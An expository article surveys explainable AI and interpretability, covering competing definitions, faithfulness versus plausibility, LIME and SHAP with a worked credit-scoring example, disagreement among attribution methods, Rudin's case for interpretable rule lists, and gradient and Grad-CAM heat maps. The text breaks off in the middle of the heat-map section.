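# Explainable AI and interpretability: explanations for users and faithfulness to what the model computes

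## What explainability and interpretability have meant

Explainable AI and interpretability are overlapping fields of research into how people can understand AI systems. Explainable AI researchers mostly study explanations that a person can use, such as the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit, while interpretability researchers mostly study the computation inside the system. Neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" has a settled definition. Some authors use the words as synonyms, and others distinguish them but disagree about which word should have which meaning.

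A refused loan shows why it is useful to have two words, "explainability" and "interpretability". When a bank turns down an applicant because a statistical model scored her application too low, one question is what the bank should tell her, and another is what the model computed. American credit law requires the lender to address both. Under Regulation B, as Broniatowski notes in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A good answer to one question can be a poor answer to the other. A letter that cites a high debt ratio may be clear and give the applicant something to work on, even though the score actually depended on the age of her accounts. A printout of every multiplication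 would describe the computation completely, but the applicant couldn't use it.

### Models, features and activations

A model, in the definition that Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler give in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), is a fixed function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). The function contains parameters, numbers whose values come from fitting it to past data, a process that engineers call training. For the bank, x is the applicant's file, and each item in the file is a feature. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a real instance. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models by logistic regression on features such as debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic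 regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w and the constant b are the parameters. With five features, a clerk with a calculator could work out the score.

A neural network is much harder to follow. It passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with each applicant's file while the parameters stay fixed. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, put the number of parameters at millions or even billions. They point out that programmers specify the layout of the layers in advance but not the structure that emerges in training, so nobody at the bank wrote down what a given activation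 stands for.

Researchers can try to find out what affects a model's output by changing one thing and watching the result, which is called intervention. With a bank's model that scores applicants, they might set the late payments in a file to zero and run the model again, or overwrite one activation with its value from another applicant's run. This helps them tell causes from coincidences, since an activation may rise with every late payment and still have no effect on the score. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that neural networks are open to rigorous causal experiments in a way that human brains are not. They also note that the meaning of "feature" has shifted. In recent work on language models, it can mean a single concept that researchers extract from the activations, whereas for the bank it means an item in the file.

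*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies "black box", another common term, both to models whose calculations are too complicated for a person to understand and to proprietary models. These problems are different, since a bank's analysts may fully understand a logistic regression that is still a black box to the applicant, who never sees it. Kästner and Crook account for this by treating opacity as relative to a person, depending on what that person wants to know about the system and what they already know.

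### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton wrote his paper because researchers kept claiming that their models were interpretable without defining the term. He argued that people want interpretability because they often care about something that standard tests of a model's predictions don't measure. His example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have treated them less aggressively.

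Lipton then sorted the proposed remedies into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he considers it at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. A linear model with a great many inputs may be harder to step through than a compact neural network, even though linear models are usually ranked as more transparent. Weights are also not always as easy to interpret as they look. In a model of flu risk, the association with vaccination may be positive or negative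 depending on whether the features also include old age or infancy.

A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Lipton's examples include written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of what mattered near one particular input, and comparisons with similar past cases. With such explanations, a bank can keep its most accurate model, however opaque, and explain its decisions afterwards. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, and Lipton remarks that the process by which we decide and the process by which we explain may be distinct. He also worries that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy their readers could produce plausible but misleading ones, as people have done. Reporters and social scientists have found admissions decisions, officially about "leadership" or "originality",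 that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Ten years later, Lipton's vocabulary is still in use, and the complaint that interpretability is ill-defined still stands. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) repeats the complaint, then sorts its models by Lipton's three levels, limiting the depth of its decision trees so that a person can take in a whole tree at once. His term "simulatability" has since acquired a second sense. Some researchers show people an input and an explanation, but not the model, and ask them to predict the output. From here on, "simulatability" means how well people do at this task, which makes it a property of the explanation rather than the model.

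Lipton treated transparency and post hoc explanation as two kinds of interpretability. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives them separate names. She calls a model interpretable if its designers built it to be readable. Broniatowski quotes her fuller definition, which requires that the model's form be useful to someone or follow known structure in the domain. A lender might require that an extra late payment never raise a score. Rudin uses "explaining" to mean building a second model to account for a black box, a practice she opposes where the stakes are high.

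In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept Rudin's distinction between inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations, but they argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified by the same tests as any post hoc method. Usage has also moved away from Rudin's. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that anyone who speaks of interpreting a large neural network has already set her distinction aside. They report that her position has lost support as AI has advanced, partly because models built for readability often perform worse.

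### Definitions that trade places

Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and note in a footnote that they are setting aside finer distinctions. Broniatowski finds the same habit throughout computer science and argues against it in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report's definitions reappear in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI systems.

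NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant part of the framework, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output, given what the system is for. Explainability covers how the system reached a decision, while interpretability covers why, including what the decision means to the user. This is nearly the reverse of the usage among researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks, who call that work interpretability.

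NIST's distinction between explanation and interpretation draws on experimental psychology. Broniatowski argues that people represent a model's output in two ways, as a simple gist that they use to make decisions and as a more detailed account of how the output came about. In his example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's program detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Similarly, the bank's engineers need explanations for debugging, while the applicant needs an interpretation. The scheme is coherent, but a purchaser who follows NIST and asks for an "interpretable" system is using the word in a sense that a researcher into neural circuits would not recognise. The wording may change, since NIST's website carries a notice that a revised framework is in progress.

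In physics, Gambhir and colleagues draw the distinction differently. They use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its scientific content, that is, whether one can connect the structure to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because a physicist can see from the formula how the force depends on mass and distance. Some formulas in cosmology are interpretable but unexplained. Researchers know how each parameter in the density profile of a dark matter halo changes the curve, but not why halos have that shape. On this view, explainability generally requires some interpretability first. In the bank example, an analyst would first read off the weight on late payments and then ask whether it agrees with what economists know about default, and neither step would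 involve the applicant.

Definitions conflict even within physics. *Interpreting "Interpretability"* (2026) defines interpretability as a property of the model's form, independent of data. *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, holds that interpretability always involves the data. It uses a third term, transparency, for whether the designers can describe and justify how the model extracts its parameters and produces its labels. Outside physics, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also separates interpretability from explainability, with a survey of current approaches to each.

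In *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis systematically reviewed the published definitions, broke each into units of meaning, and grouped the units under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. The analysis did not reveal two distinct concepts behind the inconsistent names, as it might have if the field had them. The researchers conclude that the literature does not cleanly separate explainability from interpretability, and that the two are better seen as overlapping regions of one larger space.

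No body has the standing to make any usage official. NIST comes closest, but most researchers do not follow its definitions. From here on, explainability means how far people can get a usable account of a system's outputs, and interpretability means how far people can understand a model's internal workings. These definitions fit the two questions about the loan and roughly fit the names of the two research communities. An inherently interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

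### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers also disagree over the word "mechanistic". Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts OpenAI researchers wrote between March 2020 and April 2021. At that time, machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant heat maps marking the pixels most important to a classification. Scepticism about heat maps was growing, and Olah has said he wanted a name to set his own work apart from them. He was studying circuits, sets of internal components and connections that, according to the researchers, carry out a particular computation. Some of the group later moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they described their aim as reverse engineering: recovering from a network something like the readable source code behind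 a compiled program.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings now in circulation:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of the path from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts, whether or not it establishes causes.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers whatever comes out of the community that formed around this work.
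- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, above all on language models.

Their example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B because some components search for an earlier A and others attend to what came after it. A study that only compares inputs with outputs, or only finds correlations between activations and inputs, would not meet this definition. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head explanation would then not be enough, since one would also have to show how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to the prediction.

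The cultural senses reflect the history of two research communities. Researchers in natural language processing began publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks in about 2016. They had a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP, from 2018 and their own track at the field's main conference from 2020. The mechanistic community arrived in 2021, when the Circuits researchers turned from images to language. Many of its members came from outside the field, or from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models pose an existential risk which deeper understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops, which the older group did not follow. Their programme had been new in computer vision, but in language it continued existing work, and some of the earlier researchers complained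 on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

Attempts to separate the groups on technical grounds went badly. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but credited the technique to a model-editing paper that it classed as non-mechanistic. Meanwhile, the mechanistic label was attracting students and grants, and the older group began to use it too. Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older group's venues, and another writer might have given more weight to what the newcomers added, though Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the newcomers with the field's popularity.

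The philosophers Kästner and Crook draw the boundary differently again, treating mechanistic interpretability as a strategy that explainable AI ought to adopt. They argue from examples like CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Marking the label as the important part of the picture would be correct but would not explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found units sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook add that academics have paid little attention to this kind of research, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the decade of work that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Because the word "mechanistic" is used so inconsistently, it helps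 to check whether a study described that way involved intervening on the model or only inspecting it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have one quality without the other. Other authors have used the terms "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" or "accountability" for faithfulness, and some consider it part of what "explanation" means.

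The bank could easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful by training a text generator on its loan officers' past refusal letters and having it write a letter for each new refusal. The letters will sound reasonable because they imitate the officers' reasons, but nothing ties them to the calculation behind the score. Conversely, suppose an accident of the training data leads the model to mark down applications that arrive late at night. An explanation that reports this correctly is faithful, but the applicant will find it absurd. It would also give her good grounds for a complaint, which the generated letter would not.

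*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly treats plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg think high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A less convincing explanation might have made the judge more cautious.

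Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions will improve. Yet every highlight misrepresents which words mattered to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the example is far-fetched, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users in the same way. An experiment in which people decide better with explanations therefore supports a claim about explainability but is not evidence about what the model computed.

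For similar reasons they would exclude human judges from tests of faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the correct answers does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to reproduce the model's faulty reasoning.

They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read only approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. The bank might learn that its explanation method is dependable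 for ordinary salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed.

It is difficult to measure how faithful an explanation is, because nobody has a record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. Researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions about what a faithful explanation would have to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such tests, reports that their results can vary across tasks and models and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

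## A loan score explained by feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. A bank might show attributions beside each credit score, in a chart of how much income raised the score and how much late payments lowered it. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, are post hoc, and both can work using only the model's inputs and outputs. They define "contributed" differently, and neither definition is quite what an applicant would assume.

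### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain one applicant's score, an analyst would proceed like this:

1. Treat the file as a list of items that can be present or absent, and make many altered copies, each with a random selection of items switched off.
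2. Run the bank's model f on every copy z and record the score f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original file x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear model g, with only a handful of features, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible. Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros recording which items the copy kept.

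The coefficients of g are the explanation. Switching an item off means deleting a word from a text or greying out a patch of an image.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how a developer could use LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages held back from training, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a quirk of the collection that would not hold elsewhere.

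Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged LIME's limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of present and absent patches can explain why. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear g will fit it well. The analyst can, however, measure the fit on the altered copies and report it with the explanation. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats random sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

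### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number, called an attribution, for each feature. They asked which attributions would have three properties. The base value and the attributions should add up to the model's output. A missing feature should receive zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution should not fall.

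Only one set of numbers satisfies all three. They are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies them to a model's features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features in total, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected score when feature i becomes known, across every order in which the features could be revealed.

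Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. With neither known, the expected score for an applicant is 0.40. It is 0.60 with her income only, 0.30 with her debt only and 0.70 with both. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.30 | 0 |

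The attributions add up to 0.30, as they should, since her score is 0.70 and the base value is 0.40. Debt has an attribution of 0 because it changed the expected score in both orders by amounts that happen to cancel. A loan officer who sees income at +0.30 and debt at 0 will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model ignored her debt. If the bank lends at 0.65 and above, she qualifies with both features known but would not have qualified on income alone, so her debt affected the decision despite its attribution of 0.

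The applicant might also wrongly conclude that paying off her debt would not change her score. All four scores come from revealing or hiding her actual debt, and none comes from a file with a smaller debt. The zero means only that the change in expected score from learning her actual debt averages to zero over the two orders.

The cancellation happens because the two features interact. Income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone subtracts 0.10, which would give a score of 0.50. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are known, perhaps because the model has learned that well-paid people with loans tend to have a record of repaying them. An additive explanation has no separate entry for this joint effect, so the Shapley formula splits it equally, adding 0.10 to each feature and bringing debt to zero.

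LIME can produce different attributions from the same four scores. Suppose it gives full weight to the complete file, half weight to each file with one item missing and a tenth to the file with both missing. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of 0.36 for income and 0.06 for debt. Debt now counts slightly in the applicant's favour because it helped when her income was known, which is the comparison closest to her real file. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly, and they regard LIME's weights as a rule of thumb. But 0.06 may be more useful to someone interested in how the model behaves close to this applicant's file.

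Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement by describing simple scoring rules to people recruited online and asking them to divide the credit. One rule gave a sickness score of 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both together. SHAP gives each symptom 1 when both are present, and the participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods. This is evidence of plausibility, but the participants already knew the rule. A reader who saw only "fever 1, cough 1" could not tell that either symptom alone scores 5.

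### Baselines and missing values

The worked example took the expected score "with only income known" as given. Most models cannot score an application with missing values, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define the expected score as an average over the unknown features given the known ones, and offer simpler approximations. For an applicant with a known income, an analyst could average the model's scores over the debts of people with similar incomes, average them over the debts of all applicants, or enter the average debt and run the model once.

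These choices agree only under special conditions. If high earners tend to borrow more, averaging over everyone's debts will pair large incomes with debts that such people rarely have, and the model's scores for those combinations may mean little. Averaging over similar people avoids that problem but can credit features the model ignores. Suppose the model uses income but not debt. Learning that an applicant has a large debt still suggests a high income, which raises the expected score, so debt receives credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, showing that this version of SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features.

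A feature's SHAP value also depends on the comparison group. For a linear model whose features vary independently, it is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose income has a weight of 0.01 per $1,000 and an applicant earns $40,000. Her income contributes +0.10 if the bank compares her with all applicants, who earn $30,000 on average, but −0.10 if it compares her with the people it approved last year, who averaged $50,000. Both figures are correct, but readers cannot interpret either one if the chart omits the comparison group.

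Integrated Gradients, another common method, uses a single reference input as the baseline. It moves in a straight line from that input to the actual one and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature on the way. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines, one with every feature at its average and the other with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally gave more useful results, but they saw no way for a user to know that in advance.

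### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered explanations to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

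Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement behind these complaints. Their feature agreement score is the fraction of top features that two explanations share, so sharing three of the top five gives 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. They compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One contained 4,937 criminal defendants described by seven features, with risk labels from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. On news text, most pairs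 of methods placed the same word at the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

On images, the rankings from LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and a related method, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The same researchers then asked 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and say which they would rely on when the two differed. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. An analyst who chooses by intuition favours plausible explanations and will discard one that reveals the model doing something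 odd.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses from the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to settle them. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it is still striking that people who use these tools had no shared procedure.

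The methods can disagree without any of them having failed. In the worked example, LIME's 0.06 and SHAP's 0 for debt are both correct, because the two methods measure different things. An analyst goes wrong by treating them as competing answers to whether debt mattered. Agreement does not prove the methods right either. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that several methods can give the same wrong explanation, so each method should first give consistent results across closely related cases. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach and proposes training the model itself so that the methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. By Schuster and Boge's argument, the bank would still have to check whether the agreed explanation is true.

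People can also manipulate attributions to make a biased model look acceptable, according to earlier work that Krishna and colleagues cite.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the wrong inferences in the loan example are a general problem. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, such as whether the score would rise or fall if the applicant's income went up a little. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

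Even when income is a model's only feature, its attribution doesn't show whether earning more would raise an applicant's score. Completeness fixes the attribution for income as her score minus the average score. If she scores 0.60 and the average is 0.40, income gets +0.20. Two models can share these figures even if the score rises with income at her level in one and falls in the other, so advice to earn more would be right for only one of them.

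The general proof builds such pairs for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. Suppose the user devises a test to decide between "rising" and "falling". Its specificity is its chance of a correct answer on the least favourable rising model, and its sensitivity is the corresponding chance for falling models. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a user could match by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

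The result holds only if the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as the training data or a blank image would. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour near the input with bends further away, which ordinary neural networks can do. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the models people actually train may behave better.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether feature attributions can predict if raising a feature will raise a model's output, and if the output is sensitive to that feature at all. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the response to a very small change, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much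 better than guessing on images.

These errors can matter outside a benchmark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results. As with the applicant's debt, a value near zero does not show that there was no effect.

The theorem still allows some reliable inferences about a model. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient is reliable for a small enough change. Someone who can run the model can also try a change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether any of ten features affects the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects caught, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed rises steeply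 with the number of features, but a bank that wants to know how one applicant's debt affects the score can enter a few lower figures and compare the results. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in the file for the decision to change, also rely on asking what the model would do with different inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, which applies to much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead of individual ones. In the loan example, income and debt would receive +0.30 as a group, with no misleading zero. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear suggestions, which seems unfair because they recommend defining the question and querying the model.

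### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin would have the bank avoid the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it would be equivalent to that model and the bank could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and neither the applicant nor the bank can tell which one.

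Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could closely match the scores even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

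Her alternative for predicting rearrest within two years is short enough to memorise. In the version that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print, with Rudin among the co-authors, it reads as follows:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
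- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising the share of wrong predictions in the training data plus a penalty λ for every rule. With λ at 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the candidate rules does better on the training data. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of these factors, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

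This is a good demonstration, but it does not show that simple models can replace complicated ones in general. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself says that it would probably count as interpretable if published. Angelino and colleagues' rule lists are better evidence because they also matched random forests, which combine many decision trees, on both these data and police stop-and-frisk records. The researchers caution that the lists only predict and should not guide policy, since the lists do not represent causes or how serious different mistakes are.

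Rudin's claim that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of late payments. A single pixel has no comparable meaning for a rule to use. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but she believes designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Text poses the same difficulty as images, which helps explain the loss of support for her position that Saphra and Wiegreffe reported. A credit file, however, is the kind of data she has in mind, so a lender who prefers a neural network with SHAP charts should show that it is more accurate than a good scorecard by enough to matter.

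Another reply to the claim that any error disqualifies an explanation is that an approximation can still be useful, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for faithfulness only near one prediction. The newsgroup developer only needed to know that the classifier was using header words, and an imperfect approximation was enough to show that. This reply is fair, but it requires someone to state the explanation's purpose and measure the error for that purpose. A refused applicant is harder to satisfy, because an explanation that is accurate for most people may still be wrong about her.

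### Calls to replace explainable AI

The dispute has since widened from particular methods to the whole field. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and several dozen co-authors from universities and technology companies (2026) argue that trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations rests on paradoxes and false assumptions, and that reforming this approach may only add to the confusion. They do not object to using the same tools for debugging.

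They propose four lines of work in its place. Domain experts would test and certify a system's predictions against real outcomes. Researchers would develop a firmer scientific basis for judging what AI systems know. Designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users, with experts as intermediaries. Technical researchers would keep studying how models work internally, without presenting their findings as explanations of the world.

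Part of their case follows from their definitions. They argue, much as Rudin does, that if a second model were fully faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, so any second model of a true black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The reply about approximations applies here too, since a model that is unfaithful in some respects can still be faithful in the one that matters. Their proposal for certification is more useful, but it would not replace explanations in lending. Certification could assure a regulator that the bank's scores predict default, but it would not give the applicant the principal reasons for her refusal, which American law entitles her to receive.

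Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law might forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least make organisations report how well interpretable models perform. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes a similar proposal, which *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) endorses. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that they could apply in their head. Rudin had made the same point about COMPAS, whose interpretable rival is free. She could see no business model that would profit from selling that rival.

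## Heat maps on medical images and the random-network test

Rudin's rule lists are poorly suited to chest X-rays, so a hospital that wants computer help reading them will usually need a neural network. The usual explanation for such a network's output is a heat map, which shows feature attributions as colours over the image.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat maps use gradients. If S(x) is the network's pneumonia score for image x, the map is

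E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have tried several ways of cleaning them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the brightness of its pixel. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative gradients to zero on the way, which leaves sharp outlines.

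Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture whichever class one asks about. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map look alike. Their own method uses a convolutional network's last convolutional layer. Such a network passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, known as a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. By the last of these layers the patterns may be parts of objects, and the grid still records where they are. A Grad-CAM map for pneumonia takes five steps:

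1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep every feature map Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer.
2. Find the gradient of the pneumonia score y with respect to each activation in each feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells in the grid.
4. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
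5. Stretch the resulting grid over the X-ray.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the base of the lung, their activations are 4 and 1, so the weighted total is 1.8 and the cell lights up. Over the shoulder, the activations are 0 and 3, so the total is −0.6 and the cell stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. As a result, a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia never shows a doctor the evidence against pneumonia.

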